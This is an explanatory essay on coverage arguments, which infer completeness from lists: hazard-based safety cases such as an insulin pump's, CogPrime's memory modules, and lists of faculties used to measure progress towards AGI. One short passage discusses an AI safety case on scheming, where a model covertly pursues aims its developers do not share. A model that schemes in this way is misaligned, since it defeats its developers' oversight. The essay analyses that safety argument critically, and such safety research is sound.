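# Coverage arguments: inferring that a design is complete because every item on a list is addressed

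## What a coverage argument claims and what it assumes

A coverage argument is an argument that a system is adequate because it addresses every item on a list. Some of these lists name things a system should have. For example, people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, have listed the faculties of the human mind, such as memory, attention and reasoning. They have designed a module for each faculty and argued that a system with all the modules would be generally intelligent. The AGI design CogPrime rests on roughly this kind of reasoning.

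Other lists name things that could go wrong. Safety engineers call a state or event that could lead to harm a hazard, and they commonly argue that a machine is safe because its designers have mitigated every hazard they identified. A worked example in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) concerns a factory press with three operating hazards. The plunger could trap the operator's hands, and the drive machinery could trap either the hands or the upper body. The argument is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in its plant if the design deals with all three. A second argument, based on compliance with regulations, supports the first.

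Nobody can directly test whether a system is safe or intelligent. A list replaces that question with many smaller ones, which different people can answer separately and often by experiment. But together those answers settle the original question only under certain conditions, which engineers do not always write down.

### Cognitive architectures, safety cases and red teaming

A cognitive architecture is a design for a mind as a set of interacting parts, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Two of the best known are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, and John Anderson's ACT-R. Researchers use these designs to model human behaviour and to build artificial agents. Designers often name the parts after mental faculties, which makes it easy to compare a diagram of the architecture with a list of faculties and look for gaps.

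A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash later led regulators who had prescribed construction codes to require operators to argue for themselves that their systems were safe enough. Those industries already had safety standards, Kelly explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), but designers and operators had not shown that they had considered safety thoroughly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case can miss the main danger, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

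In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to search for a system's failures. Testers might try to coax a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, and the developers then fix what the testers found. Anyone who concludes from those fixes that the chatbot is now safe is making a coverage argument, with the testers' findings as the list. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend that AI developers also red-team their safety arguments, by bringing in outside "safety-case red-teamers" to look for flaws in the reasoning.

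### The three premises

The completeness premise is that the list contains everything that matters. The item premise is that the designers have dealt with each listed item, not just named it. The combination premise is that items dealt with one by one stay dealt with when the whole system runs. Given all three, the conclusion follows, because a failure that mattered would have to come from something on the list, and nothing on the list can still cause one. If any one of them is missing, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the system can fail even when the other two are true.

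Small changes to an example in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, show how. The paper lists five hazards that a hypothetical insulin pump poses to the patient: hypoglycaemia (blood sugar too low, here from too much insulin), hyperglycaemia (blood sugar too high), electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

Suppose the pump's battery can overheat and burn the skin. Burns are not on the list, so engineers could fully address all five listed hazards and the pump would still be dangerous.

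Even if the list is complete, the evidence for one item may be bad. Hawkins and colleagues describe several ways this can happen with software tests. For instance, the test cases may miss part of the safety requirement, or the testers may run the wrong version of the program. The safety case would then include a test report for hypoglycaemia, but the pump could still deliver an overdose.

The combination premise is easier to overlook. A pump that stops delivering insulin at the first doubtful sensor reading protects well against hypoglycaemia, but it also leaves the patient without insulin more often, which raises the risk of hyperglycaemia. If a separate team assessed each hazard with the other team's safeguard switched off, both reports could be accurate and the finished pump still unsafe. Risks also accumulate when safeguards do not conflict. If a hundred independent hazards each have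 a tolerable yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one occurs in a given year is about 1 in 100.

Sometimes the combination premise is a single condition that an engineer can state and check. In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid give the example of a control system with two parallel lanes, which meets its safety requirements if the lanes fail independently. Separate reliability figures for each lane cannot establish independence, so the safety case also needs an analysis of failures that could affect both lanes at once.

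Barrett and colleagues find the same structure in an AI safety case. One claim in their illustration is that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. Three smaller claims support it, about incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and emergency protocols. All three could be true and the seven-day claim still false, because time could pass between the activities. The argument needs another premise, that the activities run in sequence without delay. Barrett and colleagues include this premise in the diagram as a separate claim, where a reviewer can see it and object.

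They also calculated how small doubts combine in a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component. If confidence in each were 95% and the components were independent, confidence in the whole would drop to about 70%.

A coverage argument based on a list of faculties needs the same premises. An AGI design may lack a faculty that nobody thought to list, or contain a module labelled "reasoning" that reasons badly. Its memory and reasoning modules may also pass their separate tests even though the reasoning module cannot use what the memory module retrieves.

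### Lists with a proof behind them, and lists without

How much to trust the completeness premise depends on where the list came from. Some lists can be proved complete. For example, to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a mathematician can treat even and odd numbers separately. If n is even, both terms are even, so their sum is even. If n is odd, both terms are odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. These two cases cover every whole number because "odd" means "not even".

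Exhaustive checking of a finite set of states gives similar assurance. A press whose guard is open or shut, whose motor is on or off, and whose plunger is up or down has eight possible combinations. An engineer can go through all of them and confirm that the controller never allows one in which the motor runs with the guard open, and a computer can do the same for far larger sets. The result holds only for the variables in the model, so a guard that is shut but cracked counts as "shut". Graydon notes in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014) that even a machine-checked proof leaves some doubt, since the checking program may be faulty or someone may have used it improperly.

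The insulin pump's safety argument contains lists of both sorts. Its five top-level hazards are the ones its engineers thought credible, and no proof rules out a sixth. Further down, Hawkins and colleagues divide one class of infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not, so every infusion in that class must fall into one group or the other. A loose definition of "commanded" might still leave it unclear where to put an infusion triggered by an attacker over Bluetooth, which some modern pumps use. The argument also relies on a list of three delivery modes. An engineer can check that list against the design documents, so its completeness depends on their accuracy.

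Even when experts judge a list complete and the stakes are high, its completeness remains unproved. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the American nuclear test Castle Bravo, of March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

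AI developers have drawn up their lists of hazards by judgment, using informal methods. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Feakins and colleagues add that it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer of advanced AI ought to identify. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, on the order of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A list with that scope would leave out a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, which could cause psychological harm well short of catastrophe.

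### From "all identified hazards" to "all hazards"

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is the standard diagram language for safety cases. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim about the system. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Other symbols record context and assumptions.

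A widely accepted way to fill in such a diagram is to argue hazard by hazard. Graydon reproduces an example from an earlier edition of the GSN standard. Its top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One of the two claims beneath that goal is that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated, and it splits into one claim per hazard. These claims are that the developers have eliminated hazard H1, that the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year, and that the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, supports the claim about H1.

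The evidence in this example concerns three hazards, and the claim in the middle concerns all identified hazards. The claim at the top is about safety, which depends on every hazard, identified or not. The assumption that all hazards have been identified, shown in an oval at the side of the diagram, connects the middle claim to the top one. The Safety-Critical Systems Club defines an assumption in GSN as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The diagram therefore includes evidence for the item premise but none for the completeness premise.

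Sometimes the wording hides the gap between all hazards and all identified hazards. One of the Club's introductory examples is a strategy that appeals to the "elimination of all hazards", and the example of context after it is "All identified system hazards". In one of Kelly's diagrams, the top goal is that a control system's logic is "fault free", and one of the two strategies beneath it is to show the omission of all *identified* software hazards. These diagrams exist to teach the notation, and no real machine depended on them, but they show how easily the word "identified" can be dropped.

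Reviewers may not catch the slip. The Club advises them to test an argument for "coverage", and its example of a problem is an argument that draws a conclusion about all hazards but has evidence for only some of the known ones. A reviewer who follows this example literally will check the argument only against the known hazards. The Club also asks reviewers to consider counter-evidence, and it concedes that noticing what is missing takes extensive knowledge of the field.

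Hazard logs, engineers' running records of a system's hazards, have a similar limit. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, in ASEMS Online's *Hazard Log*, describes the log as the main way to track "all identified Hazards". *The Hazard Log*, a text on the same practice, calls for all possible hazards, including those that seem incredible. That is good advice for people searching for hazards, but an auditor can confirm only that somebody has dealt with each entry in the log.

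Safety engineers have proposed ways to make the assumption explicit. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says that every step of a finished safety case should be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. Where they do not yet guarantee it, the engineer can add a side claim reading "something missing here", with no evidence under it, as a reminder of the gap. Hawkins and colleagues instead have engineers write a second argument about how much confidence the first deserves. For the insulin pump, one claim in this second argument is that the list of credible hazards is complete and correct. They do not develop that claim, but they work through another in detail, about the design documents, where the doubts include whether the word processor corrupted the file. Evidence that a file is intact is much easier to imagine than evidence that no hazard has been overlooked.

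The same gap has appeared in the literature on AI safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) expresses surprise at an argument about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. The argument was that scheming cannot cause harm unless the system has both stealth and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It included no proof that every pathway from the system's behaviour to serious harm requires both. The full safety case remedied this by considering the pathways one at a time and adding controls. This is a real improvement, but it still assumes that the list of pathways is complete.

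### The risk from an incomplete list

Ord and colleagues provide a way to put the completeness premise into numbers. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, they point out, the result is really the probability of the catastrophe given that the expert's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and read P(X | A) as the probability of X given A. Then:

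P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This is a theorem of probability, so it holds for any statement in the place of A, including the statement that a list is complete. The derivation is short. A list is either complete or incomplete, and never both. The probability of failure is therefore the probability that the list is complete and the system fails, plus the probability that the list is incomplete and the system fails. Each of those equals the probability of the condition multiplied by the probability of failure given the condition. Hence:

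P(failure) = P(failure | list complete) × P(complete) + P(failure | list incomplete) × P(incomplete)

A hazard-by-hazard safety case gives, at best, P(failure | list complete). This probability must include the chance that a safeguard does not work, which is doubt about the item premise, and the chance that safeguards interfere with one another, which is doubt about the combination premise. Doubt about the completeness premise is included in P(incomplete).

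Suppose the risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 if the list is complete and 1 in 50 if it is not, and the engineers are 95% confident that it is complete. The complete case contributes 0.0001 × 0.95, or 0.000095, to the overall risk. The incomplete case contributes 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. The total is 0.001095, about 1 in 900. That is about eleven times the risk for a complete list, and the incomplete case accounts for 91% of it. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

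| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 900 |
| Halve the risk under a complete list | about 1 in 950 |
| Remove the risk under a complete list altogether | 1 in 1,000 |
| Raise confidence in the list from 95% to 99% | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Cut the risk under an incomplete list from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 | about 1 in 5,100 |

With these inputs, even perfect work on the listed hazards barely reduces the total. Effort does far more good when it goes into searching for missing hazards, or into measures such as an emergency shutdown that limit harm from causes nobody foresaw. The engineers would need about 99.5% confidence that their list is complete to bring the total down to 1 in 5,000 by better searching alone.

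The effect grows as the reported risk shrinks. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the reported chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million. For a reported risk of 10%, the same correction would be negligible.

Real values for these inputs are hard to find. Ord and colleagues accept this and argue that crude estimates are enough to change how one reads a very low figure. To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, they use retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as top journals do. Papers are retracted for many kinds of error, so the retraction rate is at most a loose guide to how often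 a list of hazards is incomplete. The chance of failure given an incomplete list is even harder to estimate, because it depends on hazards that nobody has described.

A flawed safety argument can overstate a risk, but when its estimate is already close to zero, almost every alternative is higher. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety analysis ignored a selection effect. Observers can exist only where the planet has survived, so survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The earlier analysis had put the risk from one feared process below about two in a billion per year, and Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit for accelerators was lower, at one in a trillion. Nobody could have known before the correction that it would lower the limit.

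P(incomplete) never reaches zero, but a second, independent argument can cover part of what the first leaves open. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, could create dangerous black holes. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably still be unable to shed their electric charge, as they would have to do to be dangerous. If that is wrong too, the long survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars under constant cosmic-ray strikes limits how fast such black holes could grow. How much the later arguments add depends on how independent they are of the earlier ones. Two teams that compile hazard lists from the same handbook, for example, are likely to leave out the same hazards.

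## CogPrime: a design for general intelligence argued from its parts

CogPrime is a design for a computer program with general intelligence at about the human level. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives an overview of the design in *CogPrime* (2012), and a two-volume book of more than a thousand pages followed in 2014. By 2012, programmers had built parts of the design in OpenCog, an open-source software framework. Goertzel thinks of general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited resources. He argues that a finished system, given a robotic or virtual body and a modest amount of experience, would reach the human level. He does not offer CogPrime as a model of the brain or as the only way to build general intelligence.

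The case for CogPrime begins like a coverage argument, by listing the kinds of memory a mind needs and giving a mechanism for each. It is more than a coverage argument, though, because much of it concerns how the parts interact.

### Six kinds of memory

Psychologists commonly distinguish declarative memory (for facts), procedural memory (for how to do things), episodic memory (for events) and sensory memory. Goertzel adds attentional memory, which governs how the system divides its processing time and storage, and intentional memory, which holds its goals. He accepts that a single kind of memory could in principle do all six jobs, but he expects it to be far too inefficient on existing computers. The table shows what he assigns to each kind of memory and how much testing he reports.

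| Memory | Mechanism | Testing by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system for reasoning with uncertain facts | Control of virtual agents |
| Procedural | Small programs, found by step-by-step improvement or, for harder tasks, by an evolutionary search called MOSES | MOSES beat an older evolutionary method on some classes of problem; complex tasks needed more work |
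| Episodic | An engine that simulates remembered or imagined scenes | Fairly simple trials with virtual pets |
| Sensory | A separate deep-learning network, such as one called DeSTIN | Only crude links between OpenCog and robots |
| Attentional | ECAN, which spreads an artificial currency among items of knowledge | A simple version, with two measures of importance |
| Intentional | Goals stored as declarative knowledge, with ECAN dividing attention among them | Fairly simple cases in a virtual world |

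Most of these mechanisms work on one shared store, a network of nodes and links called the AtomSpace. A few linked nodes can record that cats eat mice or, in one of Goertzel's examples, that a particular person is incompetent in the context of golf. Each node or link has a truth value, which gives its probability and the weight of evidence for it, and an attention value, which gives its short-term and long-term importance. PLN works mainly with the truth values and ECAN with the attention values.

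The system chooses its actions with rules of the form "context and procedure lead to goal", each with a stated probability that carrying out the procedure in that context will achieve the goal. Different mechanisms fill in different parts of the rule. Suppose a virtual dog wants food and has got it before by begging. The goal and the procedure are fixed, so PLN looks for a context in which begging should work again, probably one with a friendly person in it. If the dog instead wants to please an owner who is saying "fetch" near a ball, the goal and the context are fixed, so MOSES searches for a procedure.

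### The cost of fourteen claims

Goertzel sums up his case in 14 key claims. He writes that a reader who accepts them should "probably accept" that the approach is viable, but that one who rejects any of them may find some aspect of CogPrime unacceptable. The first claim is that a system can achieve general intelligence by using perception and memory to predict which actions will meet its goals. Others concern the specialised memories, how they help one another, and the value of teaching the system roughly as people teach children. The tenth claim has nine parts and covers most of the mechanisms in the table. The thirteenth is that a system of this kind, given sensible goals, should behave more ethically than any human being, and the fourteenth is that it should eventually be able to improve itself radically.

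Goertzel acknowledges that he argues for most of the claims informally. He says that mathematics cannot yet analyse such a complex system, and that his team had not built and taught enough of CogPrime to provide convincing evidence.

Suppose a sympathetic reader gives each of the 14 claims a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all 14 are true is then 0.9^14, or about 23%. Counting the nine parts of the tenth claim separately gives 22 claims and lowers the chance to about 10%. The reader would need about 95% confidence in each of the 14 claims for an even chance that all of them are true.

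The claims are not really independent. Someone who believes in specialised memories will more readily believe that those memories should cooperate, and links like this raise the chance that all the claims are true. If the claims were all true or all false together, that chance would be 90%. But the 23% also follows without independence if each claim has a 90% chance of being true *given that all the earlier ones are true*, which is a natural way to read the list.

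A fairer objection to the calculation is that 90% is too low for some of the claims. In several, Goertzel claims only that a method is "one effective approach", which is easy to accept. He later weakens the claim about giving the system human-like senses and movement by describing them as convenient but not necessary. General intelligence also does not depend on the last two claims, about ethics and self-improvement, and leaving them out raises the product to about 28%.

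Goertzel also says the project could succeed even if some of his arguments are wrong. If the design falls short, he expects the results to suggest how to change it, and OpenCog is flexible enough to allow changes. If 14 independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that at most one is false is about 58%, and the chance that at most two are false is about 84%. The project's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how many mistakes it could find and repair.

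Even if all 14 claims are true, the completeness premise may still be false, and Goertzel's "probably" leaves room for that.

### Fourteen competency areas and "almost there"

Goertzel's second list, which also has 14 entries, names areas in which a human-level system should be competent: perception, actuation (movement and tool use), memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, modelling of self and others, social interaction, communication, quantitative skills, and building or creation. He divides each area into narrower skills and gives example tasks for a robot in a preschool. In one task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Cassio watches, then moves it to a blue box after Cassio leaves. When Cassio comes back to fetch the ball, the robot has to go where Cassio is about to go. It should choose the red box, because Cassio does not know that the ball was moved.

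He says the list is neither precise nor exhaustive, and he invites additions and mergers. But he also uses it to measure progress, saying that a system that did well in half the areas would have made "very substantial progress" and one that did well in 90% would be "almost there".

A percentage of an open-ended list is hard to interpret. A system that is competent in 13 of the 14 areas scores 93%. If researchers later added five missing areas, none of which the system could handle, its score would fall to 68% although the system had not changed. The percentage also gives every area the same weight. A system that lacked only the quantitative skills of a small child might be close to general intelligence, but a system that lacked only learning would get the same score, and few people would call it generally intelligent.

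The list and the thresholds come from Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel was one of the 12 authors, and the work grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They also wanted a system to do well on the required share of the areas in several scenarios, such as learning unfamiliar video games, attending a high school class through a virtual body, and making coffee in a stranger's house. Goertzel kept the thresholds but dropped that condition. His list also lacks smell, taste and working memory, which were among the narrower skills in the earlier version.

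Adams and colleagues doubted the completeness premise more openly than Goertzel did. They wrote that cognitive science could not supply anything close to a complete list of competencies, and that their own list was most likely neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. They also named gaps in their scenarios, including negotiation, complex rescue work and the appreciation of art. They recommended exploring many areas so that researchers would not choose only the tasks that suited their own test environment.

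They also saw that a system could pass every test on such a list without being generally intelligent. A programmer could write a separate narrow program for each task and add a simple selector to pick the right one, an approach they call a "big switch statement". They answer that many of the areas involve learning and generalisation, so even the narrow programs would have to learn a great deal. This makes such a system harder to build, but a collection of programs that each learn one kind of thing may still fail at a task that needs several kinds at once.

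John Laird, one of the creators of Soar, and his colleague Robert Wray raised another difficulty. Adams and colleagues had adopted their requirements for cognitive architectures with small changes. An architecture that satisfies some of these requirements can't necessarily be extended to satisfy the others without losing the first ones, so the combination premise may fail. Adams and colleagues left this problem to individual research groups.

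### Names that stand in for mechanisms

Long before CogPrime, Drew McDermott (1976) warned in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that an AI program could contain a part named after a mental ability without having the ability. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND, readers, and perhaps the programmer, may credit the program with understanding before anyone has shown that it understands anything. McDermott suggested renaming the procedure with a meaningless string such as G0034, then seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

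In a coverage argument, a diagram full of wishful mnemonics can make the item premise look true when it is false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of AI Design* tries to explain why such diagrams persuade people. He argues that we predict what a "contemplative" machine would do by imagining being contemplative ourselves. Because we do not notice that our own brains are doing the predicting, we think we have understood the machine. He applies this to AI designs made of boxes, arrows and "meaningful-sounding labels". His examples of real progress replace the mental word with something a machine can compute. For chess, a "good move" was of little use to programmers as a concept until they had the search tree, in which a program works through possible moves and replies. For evidence, Bayes's theorem gives how much an observation should change the probability of a hypothesis.

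CogPrime meets this standard only in part. PLN has rules for calculating how uncertain premises lead to uncertain conclusions, and MOSES was running software with practical uses in areas such as genetics and finance. MOSES would still find programs if it were renamed G0034. Goertzel also justifies some parts by the strengths of computers rather than by analogy with people. He chose formal logic partly because digital computers are fast and precise in ways that brains are not, and a simulation engine because a laptop can simulate everyday physics more accurately than a person can imagine it.

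The objection has more force when Goertzel describes what the finished system would do. In a thought experiment, a teacher asks a CogPrime robot to use blocks to build something the teacher has not seen before, and after a few false starts it builds a "car man". Goertzel then suggests that if the robot wanted to build a horse but had seen horses only in pictures and films, it might use MOSES to create a program that recognises or generates horses. He assigns this hard problem to MOSES and moves on to the next step, although nobody had shown that MOSES, an existing search method, could find such a program in a reasonable time.

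### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel agrees that the components would not be enough by themselves. He writes that the essence of the design is close cooperation between them, which should produce more intelligence than the same components could as separate "black boxes". He calls this cooperation cognitive synergy. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines it as a dynamic in which cognitive processes that control the same system help each other past bottlenecks.

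The main bottleneck is combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a reasoner has ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible chains of ten steps. PLN faces this problem when it searches for chains of inference, and MOSES faces it when it searches for programs. Goertzel expects each to narrow the other's search.

His example is a robot in a preschool that needs to judge whether a new playmate, Bob, is likely to become a regular visitor. PLN first looks for facts and inference rules that would settle the question. If none looks promising, the robot can give MOSES lists of people who did and did not become regular visitors, and MOSES searches for a program that tells the two groups apart. It might find that older men wearing ties tend not to return. If Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, the rule does not quite apply. PLN can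 still reason that a tuxedo is formal dress, much like a tie, and conclude that Bob probably will not return either, an answer neither mechanism would have reached alone.

The example shows how synergy might work, but not that it would keep working as problems got larger. Goertzel says these synergies are critical and that without them the mechanisms would succumb to combinatorial explosion. He also says his reasons for expecting them are essentially qualitative. His team had proved no theorems about them and had observed them only in simple cases. The 2017 work defines the idea formally using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. This makes it easier to say what one would have to prove or measure, but a particular program may still lack the property.

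An engineer assessing an insulin pump can begin by asking whether the design deals with each hazard separately. Because of synergy, this doesn't work for CogPrime. PLN handles hard declarative problems only with help from MOSES and attention allocation, and MOSES handles hard procedural problems only with help from PLN and attention allocation. An engineer must therefore establish much of the combination premise before establishing the item premise for any one mechanism.

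### Testing an unfinished mind

Goertzel writes that "it's hard to do any meaningful test" of CogPrime until nearly all of the system is built and working together. Testing PLN or MOSES in isolation may be interesting computer science, but it reveals little about CogPrime as a design for a thinking machine. He estimated that a design like this would take at least dozens of person-years of expert work to refine, implement and test, so the first informative results would come only after most of that work was done.

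Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, had already given a theoretical reason for this. They imagine that human-level intelligence needs ten components. With all ten the system works, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They add the hypothesis that on any particular task, and so on any test of partial progress, a much simpler program built for that task will outperform the partial system. One reason this might be true is that a component that has to cooperate with many others is more complicated and harder to build than one that works alone, as they had found in their own work on OpenCog. Since two-thirds of an AGI system may be as little use as two-thirds of a brain, they conclude that developers should not worry much about a lack of impressive early results.

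This may all be true, and they present it as conjecture. But if it is true, weak early results are very little evidence either way, because an unfinished design should perform poorly whether or not the finished one would work. A developer who accepts the hypothesis has one less reason to give up, but also loses the usual way of finding out that the project is in trouble.

The hypothesis also fits badly with the thresholds for progress. If general intelligence arrives only when the last few components are in place, good performance in half the competency areas is more likely to come from a set of narrow programs than from a half-finished AGI. Goertzel partly anticipates this problem, repeating in *CogPrime* that there may be no objective test of partial progress that would convince sceptics. He offers the list of areas as a guide for developers who already understand their own system. Used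 that way, the list cannot give outsiders much reason to believe that the system is close to general intelligence.

More seriously, synergy weakens his reply about repairing mistakes. The 84% chance of at most two false claims is encouraging only if the developers can identify the false ones. If they can't run informative tests until the system is nearly complete, a failure may show little about which claim was wrong, because every mechanism depends on the others.

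Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, raised a related worry in the comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's post. He expected that in many places a small change to the design would not bring the small improvement in behaviour that developers hope for, and that a slightly better system would require a completely different design, which the programmers might never find. He proposed staying as close as possible to the human mind's design, since evolution had presumably found a range of designs where gradual improvement works. Goertzel agreed that small details mattered inside most of OpenCog's modules as well as between them, but he thought careful analysis could still produce a workable design, which developers would then tune by experiment. Neither could settle the question without building a system.

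### After CogPrime

Nobody has completed CogPrime, and its early applications were modest. In 2007 and 2008 a version of OpenCog controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation and reward and answered simple questions, though Goertzel did not consider them close to as intelligent as real dogs. Experiments with a small humanoid robot followed in 2009 and 2010, and later work put agents in a world like the video game Minecraft. In 2017 the project's wiki still listed some of the language software due in the summer of 2013 as unfinished, though an editor noted that year that the section seemed to need an update.

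Goertzel and his colleagues later redesigned the software as OpenCog Hyperon, which they described in a 2023 paper. Hyperon keeps the shared network of knowledge and the aim of cognitive synergy, and adds a programming language called MeTTa, whose programs are part of the network and can modify it. In 2026 Hyperon remained a research platform and had not produced human-level general intelligence.

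Each of the most capable AI systems of 2026 is built around one large neural network. Developers trained it to predict text and other data, then trained it further with feedback and with problems whose answers a computer can check. The same network recalls facts, writes programs, makes plans and proves theorems. Developers often connect it to tools such as a search engine or a store of notes, but they did not build a separate module for each faculty.

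This is strong evidence against one of Goertzel's arguments. He wrote in 2012 that decades of computer science strongly suggested that a single memory structure for everything could not lead to effective real-world systems. A large neural network may well develop specialised parts during training, so specialisation may matter as much as he thought, but its developers did not have to list those parts in advance or design a mechanism for each. The evidence is weaker against his broader position, because he always said there were several possible paths to AGI, and the success of one does not show that a finished CogPrime would have failed.

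Yudkowsky's essay has also held up only in part. He mocked people who built a "massively parallel neural net" in imitation of the brain and were shocked when "nothing much happens". Developers have since built very capable systems from large neural networks without first working out what reasoning consists of, which he thought was necessary. His warning about labels still applies, because a developer can label part of a trained model's output "reasoning" as easily as Goertzel could label a box in a diagram. Researchers now use lists of faculties mainly to measure trained models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, for example, proposes a taxonomy of human cognition for this purpose.

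## Two lists of ten faculties for measuring progress towards AGI

A tester who scores a system on each item in a list of faculties does not need to know how the system works inside, so the same list can apply to a neural network, a design like CogPrime or a person. Two groups of researchers published such lists, in October 2025 and March 2026. Both groups drew on decades of research into human thinking and chose ten faculties, but their lists differ.

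### Ten components worth 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

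Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten components from the broad abilities and give each one 10% of an "AGI Score", where 100% means AGI. The table shows how many points out of 10 they gave two OpenAI models for each component.

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
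| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
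| Visual processing | Pick out the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It still scored zero on long-term memory storage, because it could not retain what it learned in one conversation for later ones.

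The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system can answer their sample questions without mastering the task behind them. They advise testers to reword questions, because companies sometimes train models on material very close to a test. Testing this way makes a system less likely to get credit for an ability it lacks, which protects the item premise, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

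They are also wary of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A developer can partly make up for missing long-term memory by having the model reread a long record before each answer, or for unreliable recall by letting it search a database. The user may notice no difference on a short task. They argue that on tasks lasting weeks, the record becomes too long for this to work.

### Ten faculties and a human baseline

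In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. They list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
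- executive functions, such as planning, inhibition and switching between ways of thinking.

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition. Each uses several of the basic faculties together, so measuring it tests part of the combination premise. Hendrycks and colleagues have no composite components, but some of their tasks need several abilities at once. Understanding a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory.

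Burnell and colleagues propose evaluating a system in three stages. Testers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party audits the results. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentages, with no overall total.

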